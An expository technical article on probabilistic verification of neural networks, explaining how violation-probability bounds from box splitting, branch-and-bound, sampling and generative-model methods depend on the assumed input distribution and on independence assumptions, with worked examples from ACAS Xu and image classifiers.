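# How probabilistic verification of neural networks depends on the assumed input distribution

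## What does a probabilistic verification result claim?

Probabilistic verification of a neural network bounds the probability that the network violates a requirement when its inputs follow a stated probability distribution. It developed out of worst-case verification, which proves that a network meets its requirement at every point of a bounded set, without assigning probabilities to the points. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, give a common motive for the change. Engineers often model disturbances as Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so a proof over a bounded set cannot cover all of it.

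The requirement may concern safety or fairness. A common safety test uses ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that together form a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. The aim is to bound how often a network breaks a given safety property. For fairness, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, try to prove that a network deciding on job applications approves disadvantaged applicants at no less than 0.8 times the rate of advantaged ones, given a distribution of applicants. An early tool, FairSquare (2017), handled such fairness requirements for networks with two or three inputs. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, report results for image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, though with a weaker kind of guarantee.

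### The problem

Let f be the network, X its random input, and P the input distribution the verifier assumes for X. A specification is a condition on the network's output. Verifiers usually turn it into a margin g(x), a number that is positive when f(x) satisfies the specification and negative when f(x) violates it. For a classifier, the margin might be the correct class's score minus a rival class's score.

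The unsafe set U contains every input x with g(x) < 0. U depends on the network and the specification, not on the input distribution P. The violation probability P(U) is the probability that P assigns to U. Users often want to know only whether P(U) is below a tolerance, which Wang and Tsiotras set at 5% in their experiments.

Computing P(U) exactly is hard even when P is uniform. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof that this special case is #P-complete, like counting the solutions of a logical formula. Most methods therefore bound or estimate P(U) instead.

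### Bounding a network over a region

The main tool is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a bounded input region by passing bounds through its layers. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate quantity.

For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 might have the margin g(x) = 1.5 + x − ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x) is the most common nonlinear function in neural networks. Since x lies in [−1, 1] and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds g(x) between −0.5 and 2.5. These bounds don't show whether the margin is always positive. The true range is 0.5 to 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

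Linear bound propagation, of which CROWN (2018) is a widely used version, carries linear functions of the input instead of plain numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 and never falls below the line x. Substituting the two lines gives

1 + x/2 ≤ g(x) ≤ 1.5,

so the margin is at least 0.5 throughout. The interval [−1, 1] is now a certified region: the specification provably holds at every point of it. Cutting the region also helps. If we split it at zero, interval arithmetic alone shows that the margin is at least 0.5 on each half. No probability has entered so far.

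### From regions to a probability

Boetius and colleagues build their algorithm on this step. It starts with one box (a region with a lower and upper limit on each input feature) that covers the whole input space. In each round, it picks the undecided boxes with the most probability under P and runs bound propagation on them. If the lower bound on the margin is zero or more, the whole box is safe. If the upper bound is negative, every point in the box is a violation. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the box in two along one feature and adds both halves to the undecided boxes.

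The algorithm can stop at any time and report an interval [ℓ, u] that contains the violation probability. The lower bound ℓ is the total probability of the boxes it has proved unsafe, and the upper bound u is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes it has proved safe. The gap u − ℓ is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

When the features are independent, the probability of a box is easy to compute as the product of the probabilities that each feature falls within its limits. A correlated Gaussian input is a linear function of independent Gaussian variables, so Boetius and colleagues attach that function to the front of the network and run the algorithm on the independent variables. The input distribution affects the choice of the next box, which changes only the speed, and determines the probability of each box, on which the reported numbers directly depend.

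Boetius and colleagues obtained the following bounds on the violation probability for three ACAS Xu networks with uniformly distributed inputs. They took the exact values from earlier work by Marzari and colleagues, whose computation ran for 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network.

| Network | Interval after 10 seconds | Interval after 1 hour | Exact value | Sampling: upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
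| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 3.61% |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 0.73% |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4.52% |

Li and colleagues keep this scheme but choose the cuts differently. They sample inputs, favouring those whose outputs lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fit a regression tree to them. The leaves of the tree become the new boxes, and CROWN then tries to prove each box safe or unsafe. The samples are used only to choose the cuts, so the final interval is still guaranteed. They report speedups of up to ten times over basic region splitting.

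Boxes work best with few inputs, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of features. On a census-data benchmark that Boetius and colleagues built, their algorithm took less than 30 minutes with seven input variables and exceeded a one-hour limit with eight.

Wang and Tsiotras's algorithm, BaB-prob, instead splits the problem on the signs of the sums entering ReLU neurons, one neuron at a time. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its incoming sum is negative and passes the sum on unchanged otherwise, so fixing the sign makes the neuron linear. In each branch, linear bound propagation gives linear functions of the input that bound the margin from below and above, and others that bound the sums whose signs are fixed. Bounding the branch's probability then requires finding the probability that several linear functions of X have given signs. For Gaussian X, those functions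 are jointly Gaussian. Adding up the bounds from all branches again gives a lower and an upper bound on the total probability.

BaB-prob's better variant settled all 30 test problems, each within 120 seconds, on a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and six hidden layers of 256 neurons. The box-splitting algorithm of Boetius and colleagues settled 23%. But on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, box splitting settled 92% and BaB-prob 48%.

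### Guarantees, confidence levels and bare estimates

Probabilistic verification results differ in what would make them false, although each is reported as a small number for a network.

**A guaranteed interval** contains P(U) with certainty, given P. A method is sound if its bounds always contain the true value under its assumptions. Box splitting is sound because bound propagation never labels a box wrongly and the boxes do not overlap. The boxes proved unsafe therefore have at most the probability of U, and the boxes proved safe have at most the probability of the rest of the input space. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the interval shrinks towards a single point, under the mild condition that the margin is exactly zero with probability zero. This second proof does not cover their fastest rule for choosing cuts, but it does cover a variant with comparable speed. Their implementation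 does not account for rounding errors, which leaves a small gap in the soundness guarantee.

**A result with a confidence level** comes from sampling. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that needs only the network's outputs. The user draws N inputs from P and runs them through the network, and the toolbox checks the outputs against the specification. The toolbox offers two rules for choosing N.

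One rule rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can stray from the true one. To estimate the violation probability within an error ε, with confidence 1 − β, it requires

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

With ε and β both at 0.001 this comes to 3,800,452 samples. The other rule, from a technique named scenario optimisation, confirms only that the violation probability is at most some Δ:

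N ≥ (1/Δ) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/β) + 1).

With Δ and β both at 0.001, the method needs 12,510 samples, and it certifies the network only if none violates the specification. It needs fewer samples because, if the violation probability were Δ or more, the chance of drawing N samples without a violation would be at most (1 − Δ)^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows.

Neither formula depends on the size of the network or the number of inputs, which is the great strength of sampling. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues even apply it to inputs from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. But a sampling result involves two probabilities. Δ limits how often the network may fail on inputs from the assumed distribution, and β is the probability that a run of N draws certifies a network that fails more often than that. The last column of the table above gives results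 of this type from ε-ProVe, a sampling method by Marzari and colleagues. In a 99.9%-confidence bound of 3.61%, the 99.9% is the confidence in the bound, not how often the network is safe.

An algorithm with a soundness proof can also give results that hold only with some statistical confidence once someone implements it. Wang and Tsiotras prove BaB-prob sound, but exact branch probabilities take long to compute in high dimensions, so their experiments estimate each one from 100,000 random samples. They then use Bernstein's inequality to derive a confidence level, which exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁴ in more than 99.5% of the problems they verified. This confidence level is itself approximate, because the formula uses the true branch probabilities, which are unknown, and they substitute their estimates.

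**An estimate without a guarantee** gives a number without bounding its error. Pilipovsky and colleagues (2023) compute the distribution of a network's output using characteristic functions, a transform that turns sums of independent variables into products. Wang and Tsiotras (Tsiotras co-authored both papers) point out that the calculation assumes the neurons within each layer are independent, which is generally false because they receive the same inputs. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(X) and another ReLU(−X), where X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their difference is X, which has variance 1, but a calculation that treats the two neurons as independent gives a variance of 0.68. Such an estimate may still be close to the true value, but the method provides no way to check.

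### Error in the analysis and error in the distribution

Let Q be the distribution of the inputs that the network meets in use, and let p be the reported violation probability. The total error splits into two parts:

Q(U) − p = [P(U) − p] + [Q(U) − P(U)].

The term P(U) − p is the error in analysing the network. More splitting or more samples will shrink it, and the interval or confidence level describes its size. The term Q(U) − P(U) is the error from the assumed input distribution. The interval or confidence level doesn't cover this error, and more computation doesn't change it. Without some limit on how far Q may differ from P, it could be almost as large as 1.

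For ACAS Xu, a violation probability of 1.43% under a uniform distribution means that the unsafe set fills 1.43% of the volume of the input region under study. Real air traffic need not be spread evenly over that region, so the rate of violations in flight could be much higher or lower, even though 1.43% is exact. Sampling-based verification has the same limitation. SAVER draws its samples from a sampler that the user supplies, and β accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not for any mismatch between the sampler and real inputs.

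Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) note in *Make Sure You're Unsure* that the exact noise distribution is usually unknown. They therefore define probabilistic verification over a set of input distributions and require the specification to hold for each one. Most of the methods above assume a single distribution P.

### A margin that is linear in 100 inputs

An example with no error in the analysis makes the error in the distribution easy to see. Suppose that a network reads 100 features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its margin is simply

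g(x) = 50 + x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀.

The network violates its specification when g(x) is negative, which happens when the features add up to less than −50. If the features are independent and Gaussian, their sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A violation then requires the sum to fall more than five standard deviations below its mean, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one input in 3.5 million.

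Some methods would find that number more easily than others. Linear bound propagation needs no approximation here because the margin is already linear, and the approach of Wang and Tsiotras reduces to this one-line calculation. Box splitting would need an impractically large number of boxes to give a useful bound. Among boxes that treat all 100 features alike, the largest safe one requires every feature to be at least −0.5, and its probability is only about 10⁻¹⁶. Sampling falls between the two. With 1.25 million samples, the scenario rule could certify at 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is at most 10⁻⁵, provided that none of the samples is a violation, which has about a 70% chance of happening.

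The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and Gaussian. Independence means that the 100 variances add up to a variance of 100 for the sum. The probability that the sum is more than five standard deviations from its mean in a given direction is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, because the sum is Gaussian.

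## Where does the input distribution come from, and can it be checked?

The figure of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the network with 100 features depends on two assumptions about its inputs, and nothing in the network supports either one. Whoever runs the verifier must get the input distribution P from somewhere else, usually a physical model of noise, the uniform distribution over a box, a generative model fitted to data, or a user-supplied sampling program.

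### Physical noise models

In a noise model, the true input is a fixed vector x, a sensor or the environment adds a random disturbance w, and the network receives x + w. Li and colleagues assume w is Gaussian, on the grounds that Gaussian models are the most popular in practice. Gaussian models are also convenient, because a linear function of Gaussian variables is Gaussian.

The Gaussian's popularity and convenience are not evidence that it describes a particular sensor. There is also a physical argument for it, since the central limit theorem implies that the sum of many small independent effects is approximately Gaussian. But the approximation is best near the centre and can be poor several standard deviations out, and in the running example violations begin five standard deviations out.

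People who can calibrate the sensor are best placed to know its noise, because they can take many readings of a known quantity and estimate the mean and variance of the error. With many features, they also need to know how the errors are correlated. A Gaussian over 100 features has 100 means, 100 variances and 4,950 covariances, and setting the covariances to zero is itself an empirical claim. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that in realistic applications the distribution of each feature may be only partly known, and assumptions about dependence can be heuristic or unjustified. Its method therefore works with a set of distributions that fit the available information.

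Even a perfect noise model describes only the disturbance around one input x. How often the network fails in use also depends on which inputs it receives. Suppose the violation probability is 10⁻⁷ around most inputs but 10% around one input in 1,000. The overall violation rate is then about 10⁻⁴, and analyzing the noise around a typical input would underestimate it by a factor of 1,000.

### The uniform distribution over a box

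Without a noise model, the usual fallback is to treat every point in a box of inputs as equally likely. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a counting problem. It divides the box into a fine grid and defines the violation rate as the fraction of grid points that violate the specification.

The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues, much like that of Boetius and colleagues, halves boxes of inputs until a worst-case verifier proves each one wholly safe or wholly unsafe. For a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing of 0.01, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 points (87.7%). It failed to finish within 24 hours on networks with five inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so Marzari and colleagues also give a randomised method that produces a confidence interval. For one ACAS Xu network, tested on encounters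 in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the interval is 2.35% to 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence. Like the earlier ACAS Xu figures, this is the share of the input volume that violates the property, not the rate of violations in flight.

Marzari and colleagues interpret the violation rate as the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the box violates the property. That probability depends on the scale chosen for each input, so even counting violations involves an assumption about the input distribution. Suppose one input is a distance between 1 and 100 km and the network fails whenever it is below 10 km. If the distance is uniform, the violation probability is 9/99, or about 9%. If the logarithm of the distance is uniform, it is 50%. An engineer could reasonably feed the network either the distance or its logarithm, and the same encounters would be unsafe in both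 cases.

The choice of scale can change which of two networks looks safer. Suppose network A fails between 1 and 5 km and network B fails between 50 and 60 km. A looks safer on the ordinary scale, where its failure rate is 4% and B's is 10%, but B looks safer on the logarithmic scale, where A's rate is 35% and B's is 4%. This matters because Marzari and colleagues propose using the rate to pick the safest of several networks.

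Counting every number the computer can represent doesn't settle the question either. Marzari and colleagues suggest a grid as fine as the machine's decimal digits allow, which keeps the points evenly spaced. But most networks compute in floating-point numbers, which are not evenly spaced, with as many between 1 and 2 as between 64 and 128. Of all the floating-point numbers from 1 to 100, 49.5% are below 10, so counting them would give nearly the logarithmic answer.

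The rate also depends on the limits of the box. Doubling the range of one feature halves the rate if all the added inputs are safe, even though the network has not changed.

It is safer to interpret a violation rate as the size of the unsafe set on a stated scale. The location of the unsafe set is more reusable than its size, because anyone with a better input distribution can assign new probabilities to the same regions. Marzari's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, extends the counting work with methods that locate unsafe regions.

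### Generative models fitted to data

Neither approach works well for photographs. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that turns a camera image into the next waypoint for a self-driving car. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but considered it practically impossible to express "the road bends right" as constraints on pixels. When they allowed every pixel any value between 0 and 1, the verifier always found counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts rejected as unlike anything a camera would record. A uniform distribution over these pixel values would be no better, since nearly all of its probability falls on images that look like static.

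A generative model offers a way round this. It is a network, trained on real examples, that turns random numbers into new examples resembling them. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso make the general case for using an input distribution. People use neural networks for tasks that they can't specify exactly, and the inputs come from random processes. Training is random too, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every possible input. If it misbehaves only on very unlikely inputs, it might be reasonable to call it robust. Mangal, Nori and Orso concede that the true input distribution is typically unknown, but argue that available data can approximate it.

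Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, turn that argument into an algorithm. They call it a "reasonable assumption" that someone can build a statistical model of the inputs, given the rapid progress in generative models. The property they want to prove is that nearby inputs give nearby outputs:

Pr( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε,

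where x and x′ are two independent draws from the modelled distribution, and k, r and ε are constants that the user picks.

The input x is the output of a generator g applied to a vector z of independent Gaussian numbers. The algorithm works on z instead of x:

1. It picks a box of values for z and computes its probability.
2. It computes a box that is guaranteed to contain everything g can produce from those values.
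3. It bounds how fast f can change anywhere in that second box.
4. If the bound is no larger than k, it adds the probability of the z-box to a running total.

This defines P precisely without requiring a formula for the probability of an image. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues prove that the analysis of a single box is sound and implement it, but they only sketch the search over many boxes.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) scales a related idea to larger networks. Its verifier, ApproxLine, was the first version of the system now called GenProve. ApproxLine encodes two photographs as vectors and treats every point on the straight line between them as equally likely. The generator and then the network under test bend this line into many short segments. ApproxLine tracks the probability of each segment and replaces groups of short segments with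 boxes to save memory. Finally, it adds up the probability of the pieces that certainly satisfy the property, and of those that might.

For pairs of celebrity portraits, the resulting intervals were on average less than 0.002 wide and took under 30 seconds to compute, with a generator and an attribute detector that had nearly 100,000 neurons in total. In another test, the line ran from a face to the same face with a moustache, and Mirman and colleagues proved that the detector's "no beard" output stayed correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of it. These bounds are very precise, but they assume a uniformly random position between two codes. Nobody claims that moustaches occur in the world with that distribution, so the problem of scale is still present here, though less visible.

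The main objection is that nobody has proved the generator faithful. The soundness proof takes g as given and covers the images g produces, weighted by how often g produces them. Mirman and colleagues explain that their method can test the detector if the generator is trusted, or the generator if the detector is trusted. If neither is trusted, it tests only whether the two networks are consistent with each other.

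Realistic images are weak evidence that a generator's distribution is accurate enough for verification. A violation probability depends on how often rare inputs occur, and a generator could produce excellent portraits while leaving out the unusual ones. The generators of Mirman and colleagues also turn just 32 or 64 numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, so all their outputs lie on a surface of at most 64 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space. If a real camera adds even slight continuous noise to each pixel, the probability that a real photograph lies exactly on that surface is zero, and the modelled and real distributions do not overlap. Applying a result to real photographs therefore also requires showing that the network treats a photograph like the generated images near it.

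A generator trained on driving footage surely describes road images better than a uniform distribution over pixels does, and an approximate answer about plausible images may be more useful than an exact answer about random noise. These are good reasons to prefer the generator as a model, but they don't establish how accurate the resulting probability is.

### Samplers supplied by the user

Sampling-based verifiers such as SAVER leave the choice of distribution to the user. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent tool of this kind, which tests whether a compiler, the software that rewrites a network to run faster, has changed the network's behaviour. Compilers reorder arithmetic, which changes rounding and occasionally flips a predicted label. The tool runs the original and compiled networks on sampled inputs and estimates how often they disagree.

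The user sets a threshold θ and a margin η. The tool accepts if it can show that the disagreement probability is at most θ, rejects if it can show that it exceeds θ + η, and otherwise returns no verdict. Each kind of wrong verdict has probability at most δ if the draws are independent and the networks always give the same answer to the same input. With θ = 10⁻³, the tool accepted 817 of 840 test cases, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

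Li, Zhang and colleagues state the limits of their chosen distribution more openly than most. They mainly sample uniformly from a ball around one test input, and write that this distribution "need not represent deployment traffic". An acceptance allows for rare disagreements and establishes nothing about inputs outside the ball. They also warn that anyone who chooses a distribution after looking at earlier results must draw fresh samples for the error guarantee to hold.

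One of their examples has a single input, a ball centred on 0 and an unsafe set consisting of all x with 1 < |x| ≤ 2. The violation probability is 50% for radius 2 and 5% for radius 20, so the larger ball looks safer although it contains the same unsafe points. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface. With 3,072 inputs, the probability that a uniformly random point falls within the inner 99% of the radius is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A verification result for such a ball is therefore in effect about perturbations of one fixed size in random directions.

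Two real compiler bugs show how the result depends on P. One changed 52 of 10,000 predictions (0.52%) on ordinary test images. When Li, Zhang and colleagues sampled inputs around each of 30 test images, the compiled network changed the original network's correct label in 6.5% of samples. With the other bug, the average rate around 30 images was 17%, but it ranged from 0 to 99% across images. The tool correctly accepted the faulty build for 3 of the 30 because the bug did not affect the inputs around those images.

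The tool's assumptions also allow a sampler that picks inputs at random, with replacement, from a fixed dataset. Such a sampler can produce any number of independent draws, but they contain no more information than the dataset. With 10,000 images, the violation probability is a multiple of 1/10,000. Ten million draws without a failure would support a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷, but that would mean only that none of the 10,000 images fails.

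### What data can confirm

A violation probability can be checked on real inputs without a model of the input distribution. If n independent inputs from actual use include no violation, the reasoning behind SAVER's scenario rule applies to them, and the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is the q that solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. When q is small, this bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

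The same rule shows why a short run without failures proves little. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that a network that fails on 1% of inputs still has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 tests. The table gives the number of failure-free draws needed to confirm different bounds. The last column assumes that a single camera provides only one independent image per minute, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

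| Upper bound to confirm at 95% confidence | Failure-free draws needed | Time at one draw per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 7 months |
| 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | about 10.4 million | 20 years |

Wang and Tsiotras, at the top of the table, used a tolerance of 5%, and 59 representative inputs without a failure would confirm it at 95% confidence, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The test at the bottom of the table is long and likely to fail. If the violation probability really is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, a run of 10.4 million draws will contain three failures on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none.

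With those ten million real inputs, a user would no longer need P, because the data would bound the real violation probability directly. Ten million samples from the user's own sampler would only confirm the analysis of the network, not that P matches the real inputs.

A smaller sample can be used to test whether P is the right distribution, but only coarsely. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard goodness-of-fit test for a single variable, compares cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a value at or below each point. It measures the largest gap between the sample's function and the assumed one. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which SAVER's first sampling rule also uses, the function of a sample of 10,000 stays within 0.014 of the true one with probability at least 95%. With that many samples, the test can therefore detect discrepancies of roughly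 one percentage point or more. Reducing 0.014 to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ at the same probability would take about 22 trillion samples.

A sample of 10,000 inputs will probably contain no events much rarer than one in 10,000. In the running example, suppose the Gaussian model is correct except that once in every 100,000 inputs a shared fault makes all 100 features read −1 together. The features then add up to −100 and the network violates its specification, so the violation probability is at least 10⁻⁵, about 35 times the modelled figure. The sample has a 90% chance of containing no such case, and the Gaussian model would then pass every test.

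A sample of 10,000 inputs fixes the mean and standard deviation of each feature to within a few percent of a standard deviation. If the feature is assumed to be Gaussian, those two numbers give a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the region five standard deviations out, where the expected number of observations in the whole sample is 0.003. Without that assumption, a sample with no inputs in that region supports only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The factor of 1,000 between these figures comes from the assumed distribution, not the data. The extrapolation is legitimate if there are physical grounds for the Gaussian shape that far out, but it has little support if the shape was chosen because it is popular.

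A different kind of check continues after deployment. Cheng and colleagues recorded the values that neurons near the output of the Audi network took on its training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They then proved the steering property for all neuron values within the recorded range. A monitor can raise a warning whenever a neuron leaves that range, since the proof no longer applies. Unlike a goodness-of-fit test, the monitor checks every input as it arrives, but it detects only inputs that take a neuron outside the range. If the car starts to meet a rare kind of bend ten times as often as before, and the neurons stay within their recorded values, the monitor will give no warning. A worst-case proof would still hold, because it covers the whole range, but a probability calculated for the earlier distribution could be wrong.

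Their method also has a statistical gap. A second classifier, trained on labelled images, decides whether the road bends right, and the proof covers only the images it classifies as right bends. Cheng and colleagues first assume that this classifier is perfect. They then let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. Estimating γ requires labelled images, and by the same 3/n rule, 10,000 independent, representative images without a miss would show only that γ is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴, at 95% confidence.

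## What if the input features are not independent?

Two joint distributions can give every feature the same marginal (its distribution on its own) and still assign very different probabilities to the same unsafe set. They differ in their copula, the function that joins the marginals into a joint distribution. Independence is one copula, and many verifiers assume it because it simplifies the calculation.

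In the running example, where g(x) = 50 + x₁ + … + x₁₀₀, the variance of the sum is 100 if the features are independent, so a violation is five standard deviations from the mean. If the features are jointly Gaussian and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is 100 + 9,900ρ, because each of the 100 features is correlated with 99 others.

| Correlation between every pair | Standard deviation of the sum | Violation probability | Violation probability if the network subtracts half of the features |
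|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01 | 14.1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 33.0 | 6.5% | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 100 | 31% | 0 |

A correlation of 0.01 between input features makes violations about 700 times as likely as when the features are independent. Features are this correlated if 1% of each one's variance comes from a source they all share, such as the lighting or a power supply.

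A correlation this small is hard to detect in any one pair of features. With 10,000 recorded inputs, the standard error of an estimated correlation is about 0.01, so about 83% of the 4,950 pairs would show no significant correlation at the 5% level. An engineer who set all of those to zero would discard more than half of the covariance. Estimating the variance of the sum works much better. It is 199, when it would be 100 if the features were independent, and 1,000 inputs are enough to estimate it to within about 5%. For a real network, the coefficients of a linear bound on the margin show which combination of features to check.

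The last column of the table is for a network that adds the first 50 features and subtracts the other 50. With independent features, nothing changes. With correlated ones, the shared component cancels and the risk falls. For a margin with coefficients a₁, …, aₙ and features with variance 1, the variance is

(1 − ρ)(a₁² + … + aₙ²) + ρ(a₁ + … + aₙ)².

So assuming independence can overstate or understate the probability of a violation, depending on whether the network's coefficients add up the shared component of the features or cancel it. In a nonlinear network, this can differ from one region of inputs to another.

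### The worst case for given marginals

The 31% in the table is the worst case only for jointly Gaussian features with equal correlations. Other copulas do more harm with the same 100 Gaussian marginals, but an argument about averages in the tail limits how much:

1. Let p be the probability that the features add up to less than −50. Averaged over the inputs for which this happens, the sum is below −50.
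2. Over any event of probability p, a feature's average can't be lower than its average over the lowest p of its own outcomes. For a standard Gaussian feature, that average is −φ(z)/p, where φ is the Gaussian density and z is the value below which the feature falls with probability p.
3. The 100 averages together must therefore be able to reach −50, which requires φ(z)/p to be more than 0.5. The ratio falls as p grows and reaches 0.5 when p is 69.8%.

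No joint distribution with these marginals can therefore have a violation probability above about 70%. One distribution comes close to this bound. It divides the lowest 69% of the Gaussian into 100 slices of equal probability. With probability 69%, it randomly assigns each feature a different slice and draws the feature's value from that slice. Otherwise, it draws every feature from the top 31%. Each feature is still exactly Gaussian, but 69% of the time the sum is close to −51. At the other extreme, if the features come in pairs of x and −x, the sum is always zero and the network never fails. The marginals alone therefore allow any violation probability from 0 to 69%. Some verifiers compute ranges of this kind for whole networks, as a later section describes.

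Measuring every correlation narrows the range of possible violation probabilities but doesn't determine the exact value, because uncorrelated features can still be dependent. Suppose all 100 features have the same absolute value, taken from a single Gaussian draw, and a separate coin toss sets the sign of each. Every feature is Gaussian, every correlation is zero and the variance of the sum is still 100. But the violation probability is 0.11%, about 3,800 times the figure for independent features, because one large draw makes all the features large at once. A milder form of this dependence occurs whenever the noise level varies from one input to the next, for instance when a camera raises its gain at night.

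### How PROVEN uses independence

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) turns a worst-case certificate for an image classifier into a probabilistic one with almost no extra computation. Wang and Tsiotras consider it the most scalable of the analytical methods but note that it can fail to certify a safe network. Its derivation shows exactly where the independence assumption is used.

If every pixel of an image x₀ can change by at most ε, linear bound propagation gives coefficients a and a constant d such that g(x) ≥ a·x + d for every image x in that range. At x₀, this lower bound is μ = a·x₀ + d.

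In the worst case, every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the bound. The bound then drops by ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ = |a₁| + … + |aₙ| is the 1-norm. If μ is greater than ε‖a‖₁, no change within the range can alter the prediction.

Now suppose that the changes are random, independent of each other and symmetric around zero. Pixel i contributes Wᵢ = aᵢ(Xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), which lies between −ε|aᵢ| and ε|aᵢ|. The margin can be negative only if the contributions add up to less than −μ. For any λ > 0,

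Pr(W₁ + … + Wₙ ≤ −μ) ≤ e^(−λμ) · E[e^(−λW₁) · … · e^(−λWₙ)].

Because the Wᵢ are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations, and each of these is at most exp(λ²ε²aᵢ²/2). Choosing the best λ gives Hoeffding's inequality:

Pr(g(X) < 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²)),

where ‖a‖₂² = a₁² + … + aₙ² is the square of the 2-norm. In the running example, the 2-norm of the coefficients is 10 and the 1-norm is 100, the same two numbers as the standard deviations for independent and for perfectly correlated features.

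To keep the violation probability below 10⁻⁴, μ must be at least 4.29 ε‖a‖₂. If the coefficients for all 784 pixels of a digit image have the same size, ‖a‖₁ is 28 times ‖a‖₂. If the linear bound also stayed the same, the certificate would allow an ε about 6.5 times the worst-case ε.

The measured gains are much smaller. For a 2-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the MNIST digits, Weng and colleagues raised the certified ε from 0.03158 to 0.05560, a gain of 76.1%, at a probability of 99.99% over the noise (they call this a confidence). For a 7-layer network trained on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, ε rose from 0.00189 to 0.00209, a gain of 10.6%. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, ε rose from about 8 levels to 14 for the first network and stayed at about half a level for the second. These are averages over ten test images.

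The gains are small because the linear bound must hold over the whole range of changes and becomes looser as ε grows. When Weng and colleagues lowered the required probability from 99.99% to 5% in the same experiments, the certified ε rose only from 0.05560 to 0.05818 for the digit network and from 0.00209 to 0.00210 for the CIFAR network. At 5%, μ needs to be only 0.32 ε‖a‖₂, so these are roughly the values of ε at which the linear bound becomes useless even at the original image. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly all the gain that the linear bound allows.

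Without independence, there would be no gain over the worst-case limit. Suppose one coin toss controls every pixel. On heads, each pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the linear bound, and on tails each moves by ε the other way. Each pixel's change is still symmetric and within the range. But if ε exceeds the worst-case limit, the linear bound is negative on tails, which is half the time, so it cannot give a 99.99% certificate. If each pixel's change is instead uniform between −ε and ε, but the pixels still move in step, a 99.99% certificate allows an ε at most 0.02% above the worst-case limit.

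*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the published conference version, reports larger gains for some convolutional networks, up to 3.5 times the worst-case ε. For a 7-layer network on more varied photographs, the gain was only 1.7%. The paper also states, without proof, that the Hoeffding result extends to correlated inputs if the sum of the Wᵢ is symmetric. That condition is not enough for the formula above to hold. In the running example, suppose the 100 features are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. The sum is symmetric, and the formula gives a bound of e^(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, but the true violation probability is 50%.

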